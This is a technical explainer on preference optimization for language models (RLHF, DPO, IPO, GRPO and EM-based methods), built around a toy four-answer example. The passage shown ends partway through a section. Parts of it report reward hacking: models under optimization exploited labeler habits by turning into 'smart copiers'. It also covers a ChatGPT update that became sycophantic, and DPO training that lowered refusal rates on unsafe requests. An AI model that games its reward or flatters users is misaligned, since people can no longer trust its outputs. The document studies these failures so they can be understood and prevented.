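# Preference optimization as probabilistic inference, with and without paired comparisons

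## Policies, reference models and kinds of feedback

Preference optimization trains a model on judgements of outputs, so that outputs like the good ones become more probable and outputs like the bad ones less so. Its best-known use is in language models, where the output is a written answer to a prompt, but the same mathematics applies to a robot that chooses a movement based on a camera image. Developers use it when they can recognise a good output but cannot write a formula for one. The methods differ mostly in which kinds of judgement they can use and how much they must assume about the judge.

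### The policy and its starting point

Researchers call the model being trained a policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They write it as π(y|x), the probability of output y given input x. For a language model, x is the prompt and y is a whole answer. The model generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

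Training almost always starts with a reference policy, π_ref. In *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) take this to be either the model produced by earlier training or a previous iteration of the policy itself. The reference policy generates the sample outputs to be judged, and the new policy should not move too far from it.

A toy case makes the arithmetic easy to follow. One prompt has four possible answers:

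| Answer | Probability under π_ref | Reward | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 2 | accepted |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | rejected |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | accepted |
| D | 0.1 | −1 | rejected |

The reward is a number that rates how good the answer is, and the label is yes or no. An answer drawn from the reference policy is accepted with probability Z = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, the accepted share, so the rejected share is Z′ = 0.4. The average reward is 0.9. The reference policy's most frequent answer is the best one, but its second most frequent is a failure.

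"Straying too far" needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y|x)\,\log\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}$$

KL(p ‖ q) is the average, over outputs drawn from p, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output is under p than under q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and the two directions penalise different mistakes. If training produces a policy π that gives A probability 0.97 and each of the other answers 0.01, then KL(π ‖ π_ref) is about 0.77 and KL(π_ref ‖ π) is about 1.50. If the policy instead always answers A, the first number rises only to 0.92, but the second becomes infinite, because the reference policy sometimes produces answers to which the new policy gives no probability.

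When π comes first in the KL divergence, the samples come from the new policy, so the penalty falls on answers that the reference policy would rarely give, and the new policy can abandon an answer with little penalty. When π_ref comes first, the samples come from the reference policy, and the penalty for abandoning an answer is large. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert uses the standard names for these tendencies, "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" respectively. The RLHF penalty described below has π first, while Abdolmaleki and colleagues put π_ref first.

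### Learning a reward, then optimizing it

Reinforcement learning can train a language model by sampling answers, scoring them, and shifting probability towards those with high scores. No program exists to compute how helpful an answer is, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, a second network that learns from human judgements to give each prompt x and answer y a score r(x, y). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model by generating answers and scoring them.

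In an early experiment, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model using people's choices of the best of four continuations of a text. For vivid physical description, 5,000 choices were enough for human judges to prefer the tuned model to the untuned one 86% of the time. For summarization, however, models trained with 60,000 comparisons became "smart copiers" that mostly lifted whole sentences from the source. The labelers liked the result, and the paper suggests this may be because some of them checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

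A policy under strong optimization will find habits of this sort in the judges, and errors in the reward model too. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a comparison of human feedback with feedback from AI systems, gives the usual name for the outcome: *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes "reward hacking" as language that scores highly under the reward model yet is of low quality or unnatural. The standard defence is to subtract a KL penalty from the reward, as in the objective that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out:

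$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Most papers write the weight τ as β. Abdolmaleki and colleagues use β for a different penalty, so a separate letter avoids a clash.

In the toy case, staying at the reference policy gives the average reward of 0.9 with no penalty. Always answering A gives a reward of 2. At τ = 1 the penalty is 0.92, which leaves 1.08, more than the reference policy gives. At τ = 2 the penalty is 1.83, which leaves 0.17, much less than the reference policy gives. Neither policy is optimal, and for any τ above zero the best policy keeps some probability on all four answers.

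According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the outputs varied and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. The reward model learned from samples of the original model, so its scores outside that range are unreliable. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because people judged the style and the policy had to stay close to the original model to keep the text coherent and on topic.

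The case for the penalty is therefore strongest when the reward is a learned, fallible proxy, and recent practice is consistent with this. Lambert reports that the recipe for GLM-5 removes the penalty and that the recipe for Kimi K3 has neither a penalty nor a reference policy (both are large language models from 2026). He links the trend to rewards from automatic checks, which he considers much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. Removing the penalty still involves a tradeoff. In his own group's recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the group left it out.

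### Comparisons, labels and scores

"Human feedback" covers several quite different things. It helps to separate the form of a judgement from its source, since almost any combination occurs:

| Source | Comparison | Accept or reject label | Numerical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | picks the best of four continuations | thumbs up or down on one answer | rates one answer from 1 to 5 |
| Learned critic | a language model picks the better of two answers | a language model marks a solution pass or fail | a reward model scores an answer |
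| Automatic checker | a correct solution, paired with an incorrect one | 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if not | word overlap with a reference translation |

Comparisons became the default form of human feedback because people are bad at giving absolute scores. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that their labelers struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for a number, and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores. Comparisons are also noisy. On four-way choices, where guessing would produce 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with the hired labelers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on one of the summarization tasks.

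Products naturally produce labels rather than comparisons, because a user who presses thumbs down has normally seen only one answer. According to OpenAI's post-mortem *Expanding on sycophancy*, the ChatGPT update of 25 April 2025 added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, may have combined to cause this. In a passage that Willison (2025) highlights, the company adds that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. The episode shows that an easily collected label can measure something other than quality, in this case perhaps how pleasant an answer was to read. It does not show that the thumbs data in particular caused the sycophancy.

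Scores are in one sense the richest form, since anyone can turn them into comparisons by ranking the answers, or into labels by choosing a cut-off. The other conversions lose information or fail. Comparing every pair in the toy case gives six judgements and the complete order A, C, B, D, but that order doesn't show that the judge accepts C and rejects B. The labels do show this, but they don't rank A against C or B against D, so they yield only four of the six pairs. The two forms differ most clearly on B and D, where B wins the comparison although the judge rejects both.

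A reward model does not automatically supply a line between good and bad answers. When developers fit one to comparisons in the usual way, only differences between scores matter. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predicted preferences, so a score of zero has no meaning by itself. Reward models can also be trained without comparisons. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn to predict whether an answer is correct from examples labelled one at a time, with no second answer to the same prompt.

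Automatic checkers mostly produce labels. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution, and in programming, it can run tests. Fatigue and flattery don't affect the results, but nearly correct answers get no credit, which is a major drawback on hard problems.

### When every answer fails

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a problem that a model with a code interpreter failed to solve in eight attempts. Four attempts used the whole budget of 8,192 tokens without calling the interpreter, and a fifth ran out of tokens after a single failed call. The other three ran code up to the limit of eight turns and settled on a dynamic program (an algorithm that builds a solution from smaller subproblems) that tracked the wrong quantities. The checker gave all eight attempts a zero, although a person reading the transcripts would learn a good deal about what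 to avoid.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for such tasks, gets no training signal from a prompt when all eight sampled answers receive zero reward. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average. If all the rewards are equal, every weight is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of such problems the "dead zone" and finds that it is large. Plain GRPO solved only about 35% of the paper's hard problems, even with 16 attempts at each. Groups with no successes are common when the accepted share is low. In the toy case, where the share is 0.6, all eight samples would fail about 0.07% of the time, but if the share were 0.05, this would happen in about two groups out of three.

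The practical effect of the lost signal is harder to establish. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the fraction of problems with no correct attempt and found that it correlated at −0.86 with the model's relative performance across checkpoints. But a weaker model fails on more problems anyway, so we can't tell from the correlation how much of the poor performance comes from the lost signal.

Graded scores would restore a signal, but they can also reinforce rejected answers. Suppose a group contains one B and one D. Their average reward is −0.5, so B's reward relative to the average is +0.5, and GRPO makes B more probable although the judge rejected it. *CoRPO* (2025) treats this as a defect, on the principle that a failed attempt should never receive a positive learning signal, and notes that it is common early in training and on difficult tasks. Moving probability from D to B could count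 as progress if the score was meant to measure how close an answer came to succeeding, but B deserves no credit if all failures were meant to count equally.

Training on pairs also has trouble when every answer in a group is a failure, since there is no accepted answer to pair with a rejected one. Abdolmaleki and colleagues name code, mathematics and safety as areas where a model's outputs may all be failures, and they want a method that can use the rejected answers without pairing them. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the reward model and the reinforcement learning step into a single loss on preference pairs, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 6*. It assumes that people choose between two answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. The inference view instead treats the success of a single answer as a random event and obtains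 the new policy by applying Bayes' rule to that event.

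## What DPO assumes about comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives the DPO loss from the RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus τ times KL(π ‖ π_ref). The derivation is short and shows where each assumption comes in.

### From reward to policy and back

Suppose first that the reward r is known. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective is then

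$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{N(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}, \qquad N(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

The optimal policy π\* multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by N(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. (Papers usually call this normaliser Z(x), but here Z is the accepted share.) π\* is optimal because the objective equals τ log N(x) − τ KL(π ‖ π\*). Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π = π\*.

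At τ = 1, the toy case gives:

| Answer | π_ref | Reward | π_ref · e^r | π\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 2 | 2.956 | 0.770 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.078 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.142 |
| D | 0.1 | −1 | 0.037 | 0.010 |

The products sum to N = 3.836, so the best value of the objective is log 3.836 ≈ 1.34. Staying at the reference policy gave 0.9, and always answering A gave 1.08.

For a language model nobody can compute N(x), since the sum runs over every possible text. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

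$$r(x,y) = \tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \tau\log N(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model then links rewards to choices. It gives the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ as σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. In the toy case, a judge prefers A to B with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88. When the expression for the reward goes into this formula, τ log N(x) appears in both rewards, because both answers share a prompt, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a gap between two log-ratios, where y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the losing one:

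$$h_\pi(y_w,y_l) = \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

The DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\tau\,h_\pi(y_w,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Each gradient step raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one, with a weight proportional to σ(−τh). The weight is large when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. Suppose A wins 88% of its comparisons with B. When τh reaches 2, each win for A has weight 0.12 and each win for B has weight 0.88, so the updates cancel on average. Training settles at π(A)/π(B) = (0.4/0.3)·e² ≈ 9.85, the ratio in the table.

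### Five assumptions and where they fail

1. The judge compares two answers to the same prompt. A lone thumbs-down on B has no partner to cancel N(x), and without N(x) the label doesn't determine which way the probability should move. C is an accepted answer, yet the optimal policy lowers it from 0.2 to 0.142 because A is so much better. On a prompt with only failures, an automatic checker supplies no winner, and if a person ranks B above D instead, DPO promotes B.

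2. Choices follow the logistic curve. This fails if every judge prefers A to B, because σ reaches 1 only at an infinite reward gap.

3. Each answer has a single reward, whatever its opponent. Judges may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no three numbers reproduce that. If the three preferences are equally strong, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward, and DPO leaves their relative probabilities where they were. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, trace this to RLHF itself, since maximising a reward presupposes a ranking of all the answers.

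4. The reference policy is known and stays fixed. If developers make the trained policy the new reference and train again to the optimum, the ratio of A to B becomes (0.4/0.3)·e⁴ ≈ 72.8. Two rounds at τ = 1 thus equal one round at τ = 0.5. When the model that produced the data isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues build a substitute reference by training on the chosen answers.

5. The pairs cover the answers that the policy might give. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality* is blunt on this point: *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that an answer absent from the data gets no preference signal at all.

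Failures of the logistic model are a weaker objection to DPO than they seem, at least in a comparison with RLHF, because RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model relies on the same wrong rewards. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the two methods have the same optimal policy even if real choices don't follow Bradley–Terry, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite.

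### Why chosen answers can become less likely

Suppose the data contain many comparisons between A and B and none that involve C or D. Minimizing the DPO loss then fixes only the ratio π(A)/π(B), at 9.85. The optimal policy has this ratio, with probabilities of 0.77 for A and 0.078 for B. A policy that gives A 0.0985 and B 0.01 has the same ratio and therefore the same DPO loss, but it leaves 0.89 for C and D. It gives A about three quarters less probability than the reference policy does, even though A wins most of its comparisons. If the remaining 0.89 all goes to D, the average reward is −0.69, far below the reference policy's 0.9.

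The loss permits this outcome but doesn't cause it on its own. If the policy were a table with one adjustable score per answer, gradient descent would raise A's score exactly as fast as it lowered B's, and A would finish at about 0.73. In a neural network the answers share parameters, so a step that lowers B can lower A too.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the effect "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* and reproduce it by training three models on a single prompt with one-token answers. The chosen token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely.

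In their explanation, a model scores each token by taking the inner product of the token's vector with the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Because the words mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share, and the remainder can point towards "Yes". The theory treats internal states as freely adjustable, which they aren't. Still, a similarity score derived from it correctly ranked subsets of real preference data by how far the probability of the chosen answers fell, while edit distance did not.

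Later work finds the same pattern with longer answers and other kinds of model. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs. Between epochs 1 and 1,000, the average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for chosen answers and from −258.9 to −436.9 for losing answers. Training for that many epochs on 100 pairs is an extreme test, but *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports falls on held-out test data. In a vision-language model, *ACPO* (2026) found that the log-probability of chosen answers rose at first, then fell markedly after step 1,000.

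The likelihood of chosen answers can fall even when DPO is working as intended. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that DPO inevitably lowers this likelihood, because the expected log-ratio between the trained and reference policies amounts to a KL divergence. The toy case suggests that "inevitably" is too strong. When pairs are drawn from the reference policy and Bradley–Terry judges pick the winners, the average change in the winners' log-probability at the exact optimum is +0.07 at τ = 2, −0.04 at τ = 1, and −6.1 at τ = 0.1, which *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives as a common setting. The KL identity concerns the average over all sampled answers, winners and losers together, so it doesn't determine the sign of the change for winners alone. With a weak penalty, a large fall is expected, and at the true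 optimum the lost probability goes to A, the best answer.

Displaced probability does harm when it moves to worse answers. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO pushed down one good answer in favour of a similar one, and the model became more likely to comply. Accept labels would have marked both refusals as good. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that mathematics is also vulnerable, because only a few answers are correct and displaced probability is likely to go to a wrong one.

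### Repairs to the loss and to the data

Most proposed repairs change the loss so that lowering the losing answer is no longer enough. Cho and colleagues compared several on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems:

| Method | Change to DPO | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
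| DPO | none | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO+NLL | adds a term that raises the chosen answer | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | penalises the chosen answer for falling below its reference probability | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | limits the gain from lowering the losing answer | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

The same paper proposes Bounded-DPO, which replaces π(y_l|x) in the loss with the mixture λπ(y_l|x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l|x). The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l|x), so once the losing answer is rare, only raising the chosen answer's probability reduces the loss much further. For a single pair, if every step reduces the loss, the chosen answer keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its reference probability. With λ = 0.5, A's probability could never drop below 0.2, which rules out the solution at 0.0985.

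The gains in the table are modest. IFEval has 541 prompts, so scores near 27% have a standard error of about two points, roughly equal to the advantage over DPO on the small model. Bounded-DPO comes first in all three columns, which is better evidence than any single difference, but the order of the other methods varies by column.

Other proposals keep the pairwise form but change other parts of the method. ACPO applies most of the training pressure to the losing answer, so the chosen answer's implied reward stays nearly steady. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with other measures of distance. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) samples the losing answers that the current policy is least able to distinguish from good ones.

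Choosing better pairs may matter more than changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues used a similarity score to keep only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers. This prevented the collapse and raised refusal rates more than adding a term like the one in DPO+NLL did. However, it discarded 95% of the data, and when they kept much more than 15%, refusal rates fell again.

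### When every comparison goes the same way

Bounded-DPO also has an extreme optimum: when trained on one pair, it ends with probability 1 on the chosen answer, however large τ is. Azar and colleagues objected to DPO mainly because of this kind of result. With DPO, if A always beats B, the fitted reward gap grows without limit and π(B) goes to zero for every τ, so the penalty that should keep the policy near the reference has no effect.

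Judgements can also easily be unanimous by chance when each pair is compared only a few times. A's true chance of beating B is 0.88, but with a single judgement its observed win rate is either 1 or 0. Three independent judgements would all favour A 68% of the time. Azar and colleagues ran DPO on three answers with one comparison per pair and a consistent ranking, and the policy converged on the top answer at every τ they tried. They argue that RLHF partly avoids this because its reward models underfit, which keeps the reward gap finite.

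Their remedy begins with a more general objective, in which Ψ is any non-decreasing function of the probability that y beats an alternative y′ drawn from the data distribution μ:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y'|x)\big)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Setting Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) recovers RLHF and DPO when Bradley–Terry holds, but this function goes to infinity as q approaches 1. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) sets Ψ(q) = q, which stays between 0 and 1 and needs no Bradley–Terry model. Up to a constant factor, its loss is

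$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h_\pi(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\Big]$$

DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap, whereas IPO targets a finite one. With τ = 1 and only A–B comparisons, IPO gives h = 0.5 and a ratio of 2.20 when the preference for A is unanimous, and h = 0.38 and a ratio of 1.95 when it is 88%. DPO would give an infinite ratio on the first dataset and 9.85 on the second.

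IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement, because its loss also depends only on the gap. For example, the ratio of A to B is 2.20 when A has probability 0.22 and B has 0.10, with the remaining 0.68 on C and D. Razin and colleagues also found displacement under IPO. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum when the data cover every answer the reference policy can give. Their three-answer example has infinitely many optima when one answer is missing from the data.

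### One family of losses

Tang and colleagues place both methods in one family, with the loss f(τh) for a convex function f that slopes downwards at zero. SLiC, another method that learns from pairs, belongs to it as well. With z = τh:

| Method | f(z) | Effect once the gap is large |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^−z) | keeps widening the gap, ever more weakly |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | stops |
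| IPO | (z − 1)² | pulls the gap back |

This scaling puts IPO's target at h = 1/τ instead of 1/(2τ), which only relabels τ. Near the reference policy, the smooth losses behave like the squared loss, with an effective penalty weight of τ·|f″(0)/f′(0)|. The ratio is 1/2 for DPO and 1 for IPO, so DPO needs twice the τ for the same weight.

The analysis also shows that the penalty built into these losses can miss a drift towards unseen answers, because it acts only on answers in the dataset. The RLHF penalty acts on samples from the current policy, so it would penalize a policy that answers D 89% of the time. In the summarization experiments of Tang and colleagues, the two penalties moved together close to the reference policy but not further away.

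Those experiments also provide the main reply to Azar and colleagues. With an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge, quality under every loss rose with distance from the reference policy and then fell. The peaks were about equally high, although the best τ differed between losses. Tang and colleagues add that real preferences are almost never deterministic. A pair judged only once still looks unanimous in the data, but a network learns from many similar prompts, and conflicting judgements on them probably limit one another's effect. The objection therefore seems sound for small or one-sided datasets. For other datasets, tuning τ well and stopping training early address much of it.

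### Rankings and fresh samples

Rafailov and colleagues also extend DPO from pairs to full rankings, using the Plackett–Luce model, in which a judge picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking an answer is proportional to e^r among the remaining answers. In the toy case the ranking A, C, B, D has probability 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.31, and N(x) cancels in every factor. Ranking all four answers rules out the solution that moves all the probability to D. But a ranking still requires several answers to one prompt, and it doesn't show which of them are acceptable.

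Coverage improves more directly if the policy generates new answers as it trains. Once D becomes common, it starts to appear in pairs and lose. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. On the Math500 benchmark, the starting model scored 47.4%, DPO on a fixed dataset 53.7%, DPO with fresh samples at every step 58.7%, and GRPO 58.1%. Refreshing the sampling model only every 100 steps gave 58.9%, so most of the benefit didn't require fully online training. On open-ended instructions, online DPO beat GRPO on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as judge (83.1% against 75.2%), while GRPO scored higher on another benchmark when GPT-4o was the judge.

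These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, but they suggest that much of DPO's reputation for weakness comes from training on fixed datasets. Lambert also thinks that the base model and the data matter far more than the choice among DPO variants. He lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among recent models that used DPO, and thinks the method can produce a solid model but not the best one. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 combined DPO with Binary Classifier Optimization, which learns from labels on single responses.

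Sampling new answers does not help when all the answers to a problem get the same verdict. Lanchantin and colleagues skip such math problems, which removed roughly half of the math samples from each batch in their runs that mixed math with open-ended instructions.

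## Success as an event and the policy update as inference

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt because only a comparison cancels the normaliser N(x). The inference view instead starts from a judgement of a single answer. It treats "this answer succeeds" as a random event S, and the policy learns to imitate the reference policy's successful answers.

Let p(S|y,x) be the probability that answer y to prompt x counts as a success. The policy's success rate on the prompt is the average of this likelihood over its own answers:

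$$p_\pi(S|x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[p(S|y,x)\big]$$

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues make the policy's success rate the objective. In the toy case, with the accept and reject labels as likelihoods of 1 and 0, the reference policy has a success rate of 0.6. The derivation uses the logarithm of the success rate. Taking the logarithm doesn't change which policy is best for a single prompt, but it changes how much each prompt counts when training on many.

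### The bound and the two steps

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an answer once we know that it succeeded:

$$p_\pi(y|S,x) = \frac{\pi(y|x)\,p(S|y,x)}{p_\pi(S|x)}$$

Solve this for the success rate and take logarithms. The left-hand side, log p_π(S|x), is the same for every y, so the equation still holds if we average the right-hand side over any distribution q of successful answers. Adding and subtracting log q(y|x) then splits the result in two:

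$$\log p_\pi(S|x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log p(S|y,x) + \log \pi(y|x) - \log q(y|x)\big]}_{J(\pi,\,q)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(y|x)\,\|\,p_\pi(y|S,x)\big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so J is a lower bound on the log success rate. If q gives A and C probability 0.5 each, then under the reference policy J is −0.570 and the KL term is 0.059. They add up to −0.511, the logarithm of 0.6.

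Expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between q and π. The E-step holds the policy at π_ref and picks the q that makes the KL term zero:

$$\hat q(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,p(S|y,x)}{Z}$$

Here Z is the reference policy's success rate, which for binary labels is the accepted share. The M-step holds q̂ fixed and changes the policy to raise J. The policy enters J only through the average of log π(y|x), so the M-step is maximum likelihood on answers from q̂. Nobody has to sample from q̂ directly, since the same average can use answers from the reference policy with weights:

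$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{p(S|y,x)}{Z}\,\log\pi(y|x)\right]$$

Exact steps can't lower the success rate, because

$$\log p_{\mathrm{new}}(S|x) \;\ge\; J(\pi_{\mathrm{new}},\hat q) \;\ge\; J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\hat q) \;=\; \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(S|x)$$

The E-step makes the KL term zero, so the bound J equals the log success rate at the reference policy. The M-step then raises J or leaves it unchanged. Since the new policy's log success rate is at least J, it can't be lower than the reference policy's. This guarantee doesn't require the M-step to maximize J, because any improvement in J is enough.

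Two things weaken the guarantee in practice. Training estimates J from a handful of sampled answers, and a network can fit those samples while J over all answers falls. The network also shares its parameters across prompts, so the guarantee applies only to the average log success rate. For example, if two prompts have success rates of 60% and 6%, an update that moves them to 35% and 12% raises the average log success rate but lowers the average success rate from 33% to 23.5%.

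### From Dayan and Hinton to MPO

The idea is much older than its use in language models. In 1997, Dayan and Hinton proposed using EM to maximise the probability of a good outcome instead of the expected reward. Relative entropy policy search (Peters and colleagues, 2010) reweights experience by exponentiated reward while limiting the KL divergence from the old behaviour. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) adapted the scheme to deep networks. PMPO, or preference-based MPO, is named after that paper's method, MPO.

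MPO trains simulated robots using a learned critic, which estimates the total future reward Q from taking an action in a given state. The E-step samples several actions per state and weights each by exp(Q/η), and the M-step fits the policy to the weighted actions by supervised learning. The M-step also limits KL(π_old ‖ π_new) to keep the policy from overfitting the few sampled actions.

MPO solved every task in a set of control problems, using fewer than 1,000 trajectories per task on average. On an obstacle course for a two-legged walker, it needed about 70,000 trajectories, while PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, needed about a million. Much of that advantage comes from reusing old data through the critic, which PPO doesn't do. A version that kept the critic but removed the inference-based update also performed well, provided the researchers tuned its regularisation separately for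 each task.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews this family of methods and sets out when the correspondence is exact. When actions have deterministic consequences, a generalised form of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness in the policy is equivalent to exact probabilistic inference. When chance also affects the outcome, the correspondence is only to approximate, variational inference. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) explains that some successful trajectories depended on luck, which a policy cannot reproduce by copying their actions. Text generation is the deterministic case, since each new token is added to the text so far.

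### Training on accepted answers only

With binary labels, the E-step removes the rejected answers and rescales the rest. In the toy case, A gets 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 and C gets 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. A remains twice as likely as C, as it was under the reference policy, because the labels don't show which is better. Every remaining answer succeeds, so Z = 1, and another round returns the same policy.

With binary labels, the M-step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the accepted samples, which developers call rejection-sampling fine-tuning. STaR follows the same principle, fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning where that led to a correct answer. ReST-EM, named partly after EM, repeats the cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning. All of these are special cases of the weighted likelihood above, with a weight of one for accepted samples and zero for rejected ones.

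Russo worked out what this procedure optimizes. For a single decision it finds the policy with the highest success rate within a limited distance of the reference, where distance means the χ² divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\big(\pi(y|x)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The data automatically determine the limit on how far the policy moves. This limit and the relative gain in success both equal the variance of the success likelihood across the reference policy's answers, divided by the squared average. In the toy case, this value is 0.667, and the success rate rises by two thirds, from 0.6 to 1. The identity is useful to developers because they can measure how far a policy has moved without collecting and judging new answers, and a small move means a small improvement.

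When judgements are noisy, the update typically fails by changing the policy too little. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the reference policy picks each half the time. One exact round raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which closes 1% of the gap to the best policy. Feedback from a thumbs-up button is probably more like this example than like the output of a mathematics checker, because different users will judge the same answer differently.

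With noisy verdicts, further rounds do change the policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, show that after k rounds, each starting from the previous round's policy, an option's probability is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·p(S|y,x)^k. They prove that the policy converges to the best available option, and does so quickly if that option is clearly better than the rest. In Russo's example the margin is small, and the better option needs 230 rounds to reach a probability of 99%.

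An option is "available" here if the starting policy gives it some probability. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so in theory almost every answer is available, but in practice the model has to produce the answer at least once during sampling. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, likewise say of the whole class of methods that no refinement of the algorithm will help if neither the model nor the engineer can generate correct answers.

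### Scores as likelihoods, and RLHF

If a critic supplies a score f(y,x) instead of a label, the usual choice is to make the likelihood proportional to exp(f/η). The E-step then multiplies each reference probability by exp(f/η) and renormalises. With the toy rewards as scores and η = 1:

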